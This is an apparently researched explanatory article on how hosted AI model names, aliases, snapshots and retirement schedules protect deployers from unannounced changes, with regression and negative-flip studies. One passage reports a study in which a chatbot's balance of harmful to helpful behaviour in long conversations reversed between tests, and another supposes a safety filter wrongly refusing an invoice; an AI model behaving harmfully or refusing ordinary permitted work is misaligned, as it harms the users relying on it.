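# Pinned model versions, moving aliases and retirement schedules: how far they protect users of AI models from unannounced changes

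## What does an application depend on when it calls a hosted model?

A hosted language model is a large language model that runs on a company's servers and that other people's software calls over the internet. The company that runs the model, such as OpenAI (GPT) or Anthropic (Claude), is the *provider*, and the person or firm whose application calls it is the *deployer*. Providers release new versions several times a year and withdraw old ones, so a deployer's application depends on a component that the provider can replace, adjust or switch off. Providers offer two main protections: names that stay attached to one version, and advance notice of when a version will be withdrawn.

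How much those protections help depends on what an application relies on. A wholesaler, for example, might use a small program to read suppliers' invoices. The program sends the text of each invoice to a model, which should return a JSON object containing the supplier, invoice number, due date and total. JSON is a plain-text data format that puts named fields inside curly brackets. Accounting software then reads the object and schedules the payment without anyone checking the model's reply.

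### One request and its reply

The program reaches the provider through an *API* (application programming interface), a fixed set of rules for what one program may send to another and what comes back. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a call to a Claude model has three required fields: the messages (here, the text of the invoice), a limit on the length of the reply, and the model. The model field holds the *model identifier*, a string such as `claude-opus-5-5`, which is the deployer's only control over which model answers. Most developers write it directly in their code. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined about 3,900 code changes on GitHub that moved projects away from retired models, and 94% of them edited source files rather than only configuration or documentation.

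The wholesaler's developer has also written a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions sent with every invoice: return only JSON, write dates as year-month-day, and leave a field empty if the invoice lacks it. In OpenAI's version of this call, according to *Create a model response*, instructions at this level take precedence over anything in the user's message, which is useful when that message is a document from a stranger.

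The deployer can't see the remaining steps. The provider's software splits the text into *tokens*, the units a language model processes, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* estimates that a token for Claude is about 3.5 English characters, so a 2,000-character invoice is about 570 tokens. The model then uses its *weights*, the huge set of numbers that were adjusted in training and hold what it has learned, to compute a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

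The picking is *sampling*, and a setting called *temperature* controls how far it strays from the top-scoring token. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, token $i$ has the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has written its reply up to the total, and only two tokens have a real chance of coming next: a digit, with a score of 6, and a quotation mark, with a score of 1. The quotation mark would make the total a piece of text instead of a number, such as "1,240.50", which is valid JSON but which the accounting software cannot add up. At temperature 1 the quotation mark comes up about 7 times in 1,000, and at temperature 0.5 about once in 22,000.

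Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the top-scoring token, can reduce variation in outputs, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different ones. Some newer models do not accept the setting. Claude Opus 5, for example, returns an error for any non-default temperature, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

A better tool is *constrained decoding*. The deployer sends a schema, a description of the fields and their types, and at each step the provider's software rules out any token that would violate it. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* presents this as a guarantee that replies fit the schema. (An older OpenAI option, JSON mode, ensures only that the reply is valid JSON, so the quotation mark would get through.) OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* limits the guarantee to replies that are not refusals and have not been cut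 short. A schema can also ensure only that the total is a number, not that it is correct.

The reply contains the text, the reason the model stopped, a token count and a model name, which OpenAI defines for its own API as the ID of the model that generated the response. The provider supplies that name, and the program cannot check it against the model that actually ran.

The *serving stack* is everything between a request and its answer other than the model's weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what a hosted configuration typically includes besides the weights: one or more system prompts (a provider can add its own to the deployer's), document retrieval systems, misuse classifiers, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. A router, which decides where each request goes, is also part of the stack.

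### Names, changes and withdrawals

A *snapshot* is a release of a model whose weights the provider does not change. An *alias* is an identifier that points to a snapshot, and the provider can later point it to a different one. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of poor practices in code that calls language models, gives `gpt-4o` as an example of an alias and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` as an example of a snapshot. The form of a name does not reliably show which kind it is. *Pinning* means naming a snapshot in the request. The catalogue lists failure to pin as a separate defect because the program's behavior can then change without any edit to its source code.

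A *silent change* is a change in a served model's behavior that nobody told its users about. A *regression* is a change that makes a model worse at something it did before. A provider can announce a change that turns out to be a regression, and a silent change can be an improvement. Even an improvement can break the invoice program. If the model begins to put a courteous sentence ahead of the JSON, the accounting software would fail to parse the output, though a human reader would hardly mind. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that deployers write requirements such as valid JSON into a "production contract", because release notes describe general gains and do not address the formatting rules of a particular application.

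*Deprecation* is a company's announcement that it will withdraw a model version on a given date, and *retirement* is the withdrawal itself. A deprecated model still answers requests until it is retired. The terms vary a little between companies, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses "shut down" and "sunset" for what others call retirement.

### Three ways to break, and three promises

The invoice program can stop working in three ways while its own code stays exactly as it was.

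**The name moves to another model.** The program calls an alias, and the provider points the alias at a newer snapshot, whose different weights produce different scores. If the gap between the scores for the digit and the quotation mark shrinks from 5 to 3, totals that arrive as text go from 7 in 1,000 to 47 in 1,000 at temperature 1, unless a schema blocks them. The structure of the reply can also change. By default, Claude Opus 5 puts blocks of "thinking", the model's working, before its answer, which Claude Opus 4.8 did not do. Anthropic tells developers that code which treats the first block as the answer will break. The thinking also counts toward the length limit, so a limit that used to be ample can now cut the JSON off halfway. Developers who switch models on purpose can read about these changes beforehand, but if an alias moved between two such models, they would find out only when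 payments went wrong. A *same weights* promise, that a name will only ever lead to one snapshot, would prevent this.

**The serving stack changes while the weights stay the same.** Even when a program pins a snapshot and the provider leaves the weights alone, the software around them can change, for example through a stricter classifier or new numerical code. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* distinguishes the fixed weights from infrastructure that can change. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the model returns a declined request with the HTTP status code for success and a field that marks the refusal. If a new classifier wrongly flagged an invoice for laboratory reagents as a dangerous request, a program that checked only the status code would carry on as if it had an answer.

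To guard against this, the wholesaler would want a promise of *same behavior*. Because sampling is random, this has to mean that the same request draws from the same range of replies with the same probabilities, not that it returns the same text every time. That makes the promise hard to check as well as to keep. At 100 invoices a day, a rise from 7 to 47 bad totals per 1,000 means going from less than one a day to nearly five, and a single bad total doesn't show whether the behavior has changed.

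**The provider withdraws the version.** From the retirement date, requests return errors. This is usually the easiest break to notice, unless the program ignores the error. The promise that protects against it is *continued service*, which means the provider will keep answering requests under this name until at least a stated date.

Deployers can easily hear "this version is fixed" as all three promises at once, when it is only the promise of same weights. Ristea and Mavroudis have a notation that helps to keep them apart. They treat the name as an input to a mapping, $r(i; c) = s$, where $i$ is the identifier, $c$ is the circumstances of the request (its time, its user, its region) and $s$ is the whole configuration that answers, or $\bot$ if the name leads nowhere. Now split the configuration into weights $w$ and serving stack $k$. The reply $y$ to a request $x$ comes from a distribution

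$$P(y \mid x, w, k)$$

and a promise of same weights holds $w$ still while $k$ remains free to move. Some changes to $k$ will make no visible difference. Others will, and nothing in the promise separates the harmless ones from the rest. *Silent Updates* (2026) has a good label for this gap: "pinned identifiers without behavioral guarantees".

A promise to keep the weights fixed does not guarantee continued service either. A provider that retires a snapshot still keeps that promise, because the name never pointed to any other weights. Under Ristea and Mavroudis's test, a name that points to no model for the whole of a period counts as stable over that period, so they need a separate condition, $r(i) \neq \bot$, before a safety claim about the model counts as tied to anything.

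Providers promise fixed weights partly because they can keep that promise, even though the wholesaler would accept different weights if the replies stayed the same. A provider only has to leave a file of numbers alone. Keeping hardware, numerical code and safety filters unchanged for years is far harder, and freezing the filters would be a bad idea because the provider could not then fix a weakness found after release. Fixed weights also remove what is probably the largest single source of change, so the promise is useful even though it covers less than it seems to.

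Pinning does have a price, which is a sharper dependence on continued service. A provider can move an alias to a newer snapshot before the old one goes, and a program that calls the alias keeps getting answers of some kind. A pinned name ends with its snapshot. (Aliases can end too: OpenAI lists `gpt-4` and the snapshot `gpt-4-0613` on one line, with one shutdown date.)

### The comparison with a software library

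Programmers are used to a stronger sort of pinning. A software library is code that a developer downloads and builds into a program, and the usual library management tools let the developer fix its version. Ristea and Mavroudis describe two further protections. A lockfile records the exact version of every library the program uses, and a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, shows whether a copy is the right one. If the library's author publishes a bad update, the program keeps using the old copy. If the author deletes the library from the public registry, new downloads fail, but a firm that has stored its own copy can run it for as long as it has a compatible machine.

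Pinning a library does not guarantee an unchanged program, because a different compiler can produce a different program from the same source code. But the firm decides when to change the compiler, so it controls both the library's version and the environment it is built in.

With a hosted model, the pin is a string in a request, and the provider keeps the only copy of the model it names. The wholesaler cannot store the weights, hash them or run them on its own server. Kim notes that pinning a model does not keep it available after the provider retires it. Models with published weights are an exception, as long as the deployer runs the model itself.

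Teams normally get a new version of a library under a new number, test it and then choose whether to adopt it, as Chishti and colleagues point out. A hosted model can change before the team tests it, if the team tests it at all.

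## Which model names stay fixed, and which can move?

A team can prevent such a surprise only if it requests a model name that the provider has promised not to move. Each provider has its own rules for which names stay fixed, and the two largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, both changed theirs in 2026. At Anthropic, for example, `claude-sonnet-4-5` was a moving alias, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot.

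### OpenAI's dated names and aliases

OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, the reference page for a model from May 2024, shows the older scheme that most developers learned. It lists three snapshots (`gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`) and the alias `gpt-4o`. OpenAI promises that snapshots let a developer lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". This somewhat overstates the protection, because the serving stack can still change.

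The `gpt-4o` alias points to the August snapshot, so developers who take it to mean the newest GPT-4o are wrong. In a forum thread called *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when the alias had started pointing there. The replies included a homemade list of aliases and their targets, and a recollection that OpenAI had moved `gpt-4o` off the May snapshot about a month after the August one came out, but no official record. One person guessed that OpenAI had never moved the alias to the November snapshot because that version lacks predicted outputs, and the move could have broken programs that use them. Predicted outputs speed up replies when most of the text is known in advance.

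The same reply pointed out that most OpenAI aliases have only ever had one possible target. These aliases could move but never have. In *Clarification needed*, another forum thread, a developer running `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` in production asked whether plain `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after that snapshot was shut down in December 2026. Another user answered that the short name is just a pointer to the dated model, so switching to it would not help unless OpenAI gave it a new target.

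Some aliases do move. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on January 13, 2026 the company pointed `gpt-realtime-mini`, `gpt-audio-mini`, `sora-2` and two other names at snapshots from December 2025, and gave the dated names of the old snapshots for anyone who needed them. It had released the new audio snapshots on December 15, so developers had four weeks to test them under their dated names. But the entry announcing the move has the same date as the move, and OpenAI sets no notice period for these aliases. One person in the alias thread complained that OpenAI had repointed some audio models without announcing it.

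### Names that follow ChatGPT

The name `chat-latest` is meant to move with whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* warns that the snapshot behind the name "will be regularly updated" and recommends a different model for production. OpenAI introduced the name on May 5, 2026 and had changed the model behind it at least five times by November 24, at intervals of three to nine weeks. The name's definition also changed, from the "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model available to paying subscribers by August.

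Before that, OpenAI put version numbers in these names, which made them look more stable than they were. It released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on March 3, 2026 and pointed it at a newer model 13 days later. `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` lasted two months before its first move. (OpenAI later scheduled both for shutdown on August 10.)

A deployer using one of these names may learn very little about what has changed. Willison (2025) reported in *27th March 2025* that the release notes for an update to `chatgpt-4o-latest`, an earlier name of this type, amounted to a single tweet.

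### Can a GPT-6 name change underneath?

OpenAI's recent main models have no date in their names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives `gpt-6-astra` as the "default snapshot" and as the only entry in its list of snapshots and aliases. The list appears under the same sentence about consistent behavior as GPT-4o's. *GPT-5.6 Sol* does the same for a model released in July 2026. OpenAI seems to have dropped the dates that summer, because a user's alias list in *Clarification needed* still includes a dated version of GPT-5.5 from April.

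The lists are not quite complete. On its GPT-5.6 Sol page, OpenAI gives what it calls a list of all available snapshots and aliases, but omits `gpt-5.6`, which it describes elsewhere on the page as an alias for that model. If a list shows no dated name for a model, that is good evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

OpenAI announced `gpt-6.1-sol` on September 29, 2026 under that name alone, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to put either that name or one of three other undated names in the model field. By analogy with Astra, `gpt-6.1-sol` is most likely a snapshot in its own right. OpenAI's handling of the model's predecessor, `gpt-6-sol`, also suggests this. OpenAI had released `gpt-6-sol` only a week earlier and could have moved that name to the better model. Instead, it created a new name, kept the old one, and advised developers to read the migration guidance before switching.

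Between those two releases, however, OpenAI changed how `gpt-6-sol` behaved. On September 25 it fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers the model can process. The bug had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. OpenAI recommended that developers who send images rerun their evaluations, but it did not issue new identifiers or say whether any weights had changed. When it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February, it had said that the weights were the same.

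The behavior behind a GPT-6 name can change, and it has at least once. That change was public and repaired a faulty image encoding, so few people would refuse it. But a wholesaler that sent invoices as scanned images, and had tuned its prompt around the faulty encoding, had no earlier version to go back to. A dated name might not have helped. OpenAI made a similar image fix to GPT-5.4 in March, when that model had a dated snapshot, and the announcement did not mention a way to keep the old encoding.

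### Anthropic's undated identifiers

Claude models before the 4.6 generation have a date in their identifiers, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. On Anthropic's own API they also have shorter aliases, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which point to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. In autumn 2025 Anthropic told developers that it typically moved an alias within a week of releasing a new snapshot, and recommended the dated names for production.

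Anthropic dropped the date from its model names starting with the 4.6 generation. A name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` or `claude-opus-5` now identifies a fixed snapshot directly, rather than pointing to a dated version, and any updated model gets a new identifier. Anthropic promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID", which is the firmest wording any of these providers uses.

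Many developers took the new names for aliases, which Anthropic now describes as a common misconception. The mistake is understandable, because the new snapshot names have the same form as the old aliases, developers had learned from `gpt-4o` that an undated name can move, and Anthropic had been telling them to rely on the date. As late as April 2026, tianpan.co's *API Design for AI-Powered Endpoints* (2026), a developer's guide, called the date suffix "the stability guarantee" in Anthropic's names, which was correct for its example, a Claude 3.5 model. Specialists make mistakes here too. *Silent Updates* uses `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias in one passage and describes Claude identifiers from 4.6 onward as immutable in another.

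Mistaking a fixed name for a moving alias is fairly harmless. A developer who thinks that `claude-sonnet-4-6` can move may waste time looking for a dated version, or wait for improvements that will never arrive under that name. The opposite mistake, treating an older alias as a fixed snapshot, is riskier because Anthropic could point the alias to a different snapshot. The aliases for models from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 have had no other snapshot to move to, since Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows only one dated snapshot for each model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had two, from June and October 2024.

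The old scheme of dated model identifiers is also disappearing. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. After that, Claude Haiku 4.5 will be the only model on Anthropic's API that still uses the scheme.

In the same document, Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that "will no longer receive updates", which seems to imply that active models do receive them. That is hard to reconcile with its promise never to update the weights or configuration of an existing identifier. Anthropic does not define "updates". The word might mean support for new API features or changes to the serving software. It might also mean new snapshots behind an old alias, in which case the phrase is left over from the earlier naming scheme. Anthropic's statement about weights is the better guide because it addresses the question directly, and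 in any case no model in its status table was marked as legacy in late November 2026.

The word "configuration", which Anthropic promises not to change, is also vague. Anthropic classes the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic as infrastructure that can change, so "configuration" can't include everything around the weights.

Deployers who use Claude through another company's cloud need a different name for the same snapshot. Claude Haiku 4.5 is `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on Anthropic's API, `anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0` on Amazon Bedrock and `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud. The `v1` in the Amazon name is easy to mistake for a model version, and Anthropic dropped it after Claude Opus 4.6.

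### Google's "usually"

Google sorts the names on its Gemini API into stable, preview, latest and experimental. In a version of its model list from around mid-2026, before Gemini 4, Google recommends that most production applications use a specific stable model, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, and says that stable models "usually don't change". It does not say what the exceptions are or whether it would announce one. Google may only mean that the software serving the model can change, but the wording also allows new weights.

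Preview names, such as `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025`, point to models that Google considers usable in production but may deprecate with as little as two weeks' notice. Google does not promise that experimental models will stay stable or available.

A "latest" name, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, moves with every new release of its type of model, and Google promises an email two weeks before each swap. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises such a warning for its aliases. Two weeks is enough to run a prepared set of tests, but not to rewrite much. The new target can be a stable, preview or experimental release, so a program that calls `gemini-flash-latest` could move from a stable model to one that Google describes as typically unsuitable for production.

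Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, has its own "auto-updated aliases". These always point to the latest stable version, and Google Cloud mentions no warning before they move. In a list from the first half of 2026, the alias `gemini-2.0-flash` points to `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, so a customer could pin the model by adding the suffix. Customers can't do this with the next generation, because `gemini-2.5-flash` is listed as both the alias and the stable version it points to. If Google released a second stable version of that model, the rule for aliases suggests that the name would move to it, and customers would have no more specific name to pin.

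### One DeepSeek name, ten releases

The moving name with the longest documented history is `deepseek-chat`, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It has been available since May 2024, and *Silent Updates* counts ten documented releases under it over nineteen months, or about one every two months. At one point DeepSeek upgraded both `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder` to DeepSeek V2.5 and kept both names for backward compatibility, so developers who had chosen one for conversation and the other for programming were then calling the same model.

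DeepSeek recorded these releases in public notes. The invoice program would have kept running, though the replies it received might have differed. DeepSeek kept answering old requests, but not with the same weights, so a test result labeled only `deepseek-chat`, with no date, does not identify a model.

### Reading the version from the reply

A deployer can check which version the provider reports by reading the `model` field in the reply. With OpenAI's Python library, this takes two lines:

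```python
reply = client.responses.create(model="gpt-4o", input=invoice_text)
print(reply.model)
```

If the second line prints `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, the alias was pointing to the August snapshot when the request arrived. Anthropic's replies have a field with the same name. A program that stores this value with the date of every call builds the record that the developer in the alias thread was looking for, and it can raise an alarm when the value changes. The alarm comes after the alias has moved, so it limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

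The value is still only the provider's claim, and *Silent Updates* found no public way for outsiders to confirm it at any of the nine providers it examined. None of the nine disclosed in its replies which route a request had taken.

A change in the returned model name is good evidence that a different version answered. If the name stays the same, that is much weaker evidence that nothing changed, especially when the name is undated. A log that showed `gpt-6-sol` every day from the model's release on September 22, 2026 to the end of that month would not show the image fix on the 25th. If a provider returns the alias it received, the log will also look the same however often the model changes.

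The table below covers moves from one model to another under the same name. Warnings before retirement are a separate matter.

| Provider | Type of name | Example | Can it move? | Notice promised before a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshot | `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | No | Not applicable |
| OpenAI | Undated alias | `gpt-4o` | Yes, though many never have | None stated |
| OpenAI | Undated snapshot | `gpt-6-astra` | Not to another model, going by its "snapshot" label | None stated |
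| OpenAI | Chat name | `chat-latest` | Yes, regularly | None stated |
| Anthropic | Dated snapshot (before 4.6) | `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` | No | Not applicable |
| Anthropic | Alias (before 4.6) | `claude-opus-4-5` | Yes, to a newer snapshot of the same version | None stated |
| Anthropic | Undated snapshot (4.6 and later) | `claude-opus-5-5` | No | Not applicable |
| Google, Gemini API | Stable | `gemini-3.5-flash` | "Usually" not | None stated |
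| Google, Gemini API | Preview | `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025` | Not stated | None stated |
| Google, Gemini API | Latest | `gemini-flash-latest` | Yes, with every new release | Two weeks, by email |
| Google, Gemini API | Experimental | Varies | Yes, "not stable" | None stated |
| Google Cloud | Auto-updated alias | `gemini-2.0-flash` | Yes, to the latest stable version | None stated |
| DeepSeek | Undated alias | `deepseek-chat` | Yes, ten releases in nineteen months | None known; release notes record the changes |

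## What goes wrong when the model behind a name is replaced?

When DeepSeek moved `deepseek-chat` to a new release, its customers' unchanged prompts went to a different model. The damage from such a swap varies widely. In tests from October 2026 that kept the prompt the same, 2.3% of inputs went from a right answer to a wrong one between one version and its successor, and 28.0% did so between another pair.

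### The same prompt on a newer model

Those figures come from Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, which kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. The task was to grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. Human assessors had already graded the same pairs for search-engine evaluations in 2019 and 2020, and their grades served as the correct answers. The researchers used two published prompts. UMBRELA asks for the grade directly. EXAM asks the model to rate how well the passage answers each question on a fixed list, and software turns those ratings into a grade.

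| Change of version | Prompt | Correct grades, 2019 data | Correct grades, 2020 data | Newly wrong, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | UMBRELA | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | EXAM | 39.0% to 45.1% | 50.4% to 51.4% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 42.7% to 47.6% | 44.2% to 53.3% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | EXAM | 44.8% to 52.2% | 52.9% to 54.1% | 11.5% |
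| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | UMBRELA | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | UMBRELA | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3% |

The last column shows how many of the old model's correct grades the new model lost. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of those correct grades, but their accuracy figures are consistent only with a share of all pairs. GPT-4o mini was right on about 58% of pairs. Losing 28% of those would lower accuracy by at most about 16 points, but GPT-5 mini scored about 21 points lower. As a share of all pairs, 28% means that GPT-5 mini failed on nearly half of the pairs that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly.

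The first two rows concern the same change of model on the same data. A team using UMBRELA would have found the new version far worse, while a team using EXAM would have seen a modest improvement. A deployer therefore can't learn much from another team's good experience with an upgrade.

To find out why newer versions failed, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models. With UMBRELA, 31% of the new failures occurred because the newer model focused on one keyword or detail and overlooked the passage as a whole. Another 5% were formatting errors. With EXAM, the newer model reasoned soundly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning in 18% of the new failures. These percentages are rough because a model from the family being tested classified the failures, and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

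Randomness explains little of the change in accuracy. When Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times on the 2019 data, the share of correct grades varied by less than 0.1 points. But individual grades can still flip in both directions and cancel out, so some of the 2.3% in the last row may be noise.

Formatting matters more to the wholesaler's invoice program than to a search grader. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 coding prompts by hand on seven Claude models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Authentication and database code stayed fairly consistent, but the output varied more on tasks that called for JSON. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in an extra object of metadata. Accounting software that looks for a `total` field at the top level would not find it. The researchers used Claude's web interface and ran each prompt only three to five times, so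 these examples show what can happen but don't give a reliable rate.

Some changes would pass any formatting check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a single API name that OpenAI can point to a different model. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed by the second test. A new model behind the name is an obvious explanation, although a change to the serving stack could have contributed.

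### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a single input that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, use a measure called the *negative flip rate*. For $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, an old model $M_1$ and a new model $M_2$, it is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[M_1(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ M_2(x_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

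where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A *positive flip* is the reverse, an old failure that the new version gets right. Accuracy changes only by the difference between the two:

$$\text{new accuracy} = \text{old accuracy} - \text{negative flips} + \text{positive flips}$$

Suppose the wholesaler has 100 test invoices. The old model reads 80 of them correctly and the new one reads 85, but the new model misreads 6 that the old one read correctly. It must therefore have correctly read 11 that the old one misread.

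| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The 6 new failures are 7.5% of what the old version got right and 40% of the new version's errors. They can't be counted from the two accuracy scores alone, because a rise from 80% to 85% is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 15 new failures. If the two models made their mistakes independently, the expected number would be 12 (0.80 × 0.15 × 100).

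This upgrade may not be an improvement if the wholesaler has adapted to the old errors. Suppose its staff have learned which invoices the model misreads, perhaps those from suppliers who write the total by hand, and send those 20 to a clerk, who catches every error. After the swap, the clerk still checks the same 20 invoices, although the new model reads 11 of them correctly, and the 6 it newly misreads go straight to payment. Accuracy has risen by 5 points, but wrong payments have gone from zero to 6 per 100 invoices. Echterhoff and colleagues make a similar point about users who have learned to cope with a model's mistakes. They suggest also counting inputs that both versions get wrong in different ways, which the ordinary negative flip rate ignores.

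Reversing an upgrade also causes new errors, because it turns every positive flip into a negative one. In the invoice example, returning to the old version would break 11 invoices. Yu and colleagues found that moving from the open-weight model Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7% of the grades newly wrong under UMBRELA, while moving back made 21.8% newly wrong.

Echterhoff and colleagues measured how often answers flipped between right and wrong when the base model changed. They used open-weight models and fine-tuned both the old and new versions for each task. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a described situation continues, rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong and slightly more went from wrong to right. On a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 24.45% to 33.09%, but the answers to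 8.49% of the problems went from right to wrong. That was about a third of the problems the older model had solved.

They generally found more flips when the two versions had similar accuracy. The upgrade from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, two small Microsoft models, raised the HellaSwag score by 8 points with only 3.09% negative flips. The flip rate between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash was low even though their scores were similar, probably because of how the versions were developed. Meta trained Llama 2 on more data than Llama 1, whereas Yu and colleagues describe the later Gemini Flash releases as a series of refinements. Two models can reach the same score in quite different ways, so an unchanged benchmark score is poor evidence that a swap is safe.

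Training can reduce negative flips below the rates above. One method, MUSCLE, adds a small set of adjustable weights to the new model and trains them to follow the old model's token scores wherever the model in training predicts the wrong token. It cut the HellaSwag negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 by about 40%, to 6.1%, and also raised accuracy. But the method requires both models' token scores and the ability to train the new model. The wholesaler has neither for a typical hosted model, so a provider would have to do this for it.

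### A better prompt can become the worse one

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested how updates to hosted models affect prompts. They compared five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, and treated each of the ten older-newer pairs as a possible update. The models labelled text as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts and two datasets, one of 1,000 general online comments and one of 174 GitHub discussions. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of model pair, prompt and dataset, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong.

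Even among the updates that raised accuracy, 87.9% made at least one previously correct prediction wrong. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an update counts even if it introduces only one such error among 174 or 1,000 items.

In most of the ten pairs, developers would have switched models by editing their code, as in the move from `text-davinci-003` to `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`. But one pair consists of the March and June 2023 snapshots behind the same alias, `gpt-3.5-turbo`. On the general comments, a simple instruction scored 76.7% with the March snapshot and 67.1% with the June one. The same instruction followed by two worked examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. A developer choosing between these two prompts in spring would have picked the simple one, which scored about ten points lower than the other after the alias moved.

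(These accuracy scores need some care. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that answered "non-toxic" every time would have scored 95.9% and beaten every model in the study. Most of the errors were false alarms.)

Ma and colleagues tested whether the regressions were mainly borderline cases, where the model was close to guessing, by asking for each label 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 63.8% of the regressions, the model gave the same label every time, which suggests that most were not borderline. On the GitHub data, 90% of regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. A moderation team would have seen abuse getting through, even if the overall score looked tolerable.

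Fixing prompts after a change of model takes longer than the code edits suggest. In Kim's sample of open-source projects, applications that only send prompts needed a median of 6 changed lines in 2 files to move off a retired model. Applications with agents needed 63 lines, and those with fine-tuned models needed 693 lines in 14 files, because fine-tuning has to start again on the new base model. These counts leave out the time spent finding which prompts have stopped working. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software firm Tursio took a couple of months to make its first move to a new model version. Tursio later cut this to a couple of weeks with a structured process of running tests, rewriting the prompts that failed and testing again. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen products built on language models, which has had to migrate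 to a new model roughly every 12 months.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changing model behavior, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The revised paper covers eight tasks: two kinds of math problem, sensitive questions, an opinion survey, questions that require several Wikipedia searches, programming, a medical licensing exam and visual puzzles. The researchers sent each version the same prompts at a temperature of 0.1.

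To test programming, the researchers took 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises that runs submitted programs against tests. The prompt asked for code only, and the researchers submitted each reply unedited. The share of replies that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June for GPT-4, and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5.

The June versions had started to put markers around the code in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. A chat window uses these markers to display code in a box, but a Python interpreter treats them as a syntax error. When Chen and colleagues removed the text that wasn't code, the March version of GPT-4 still scored 52%, but the June version scored 70%. The June version was better at solving the problems but much worse at returning a reply that a program could use.

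The reverse happened on the Wikipedia task, where GPT-4's exact-match score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. LangChain, the software that ran the searches, required each reply to be in a set format. In one of the researchers' examples, the March version found the right answer, but LangChain could not parse the reply and returned an error. Much of the increase may therefore be due to better formatting rather than greater knowledge.

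Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey differed between the March and June versions. When they ran the survey twice on the same version, 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains only part of the difference between versions.

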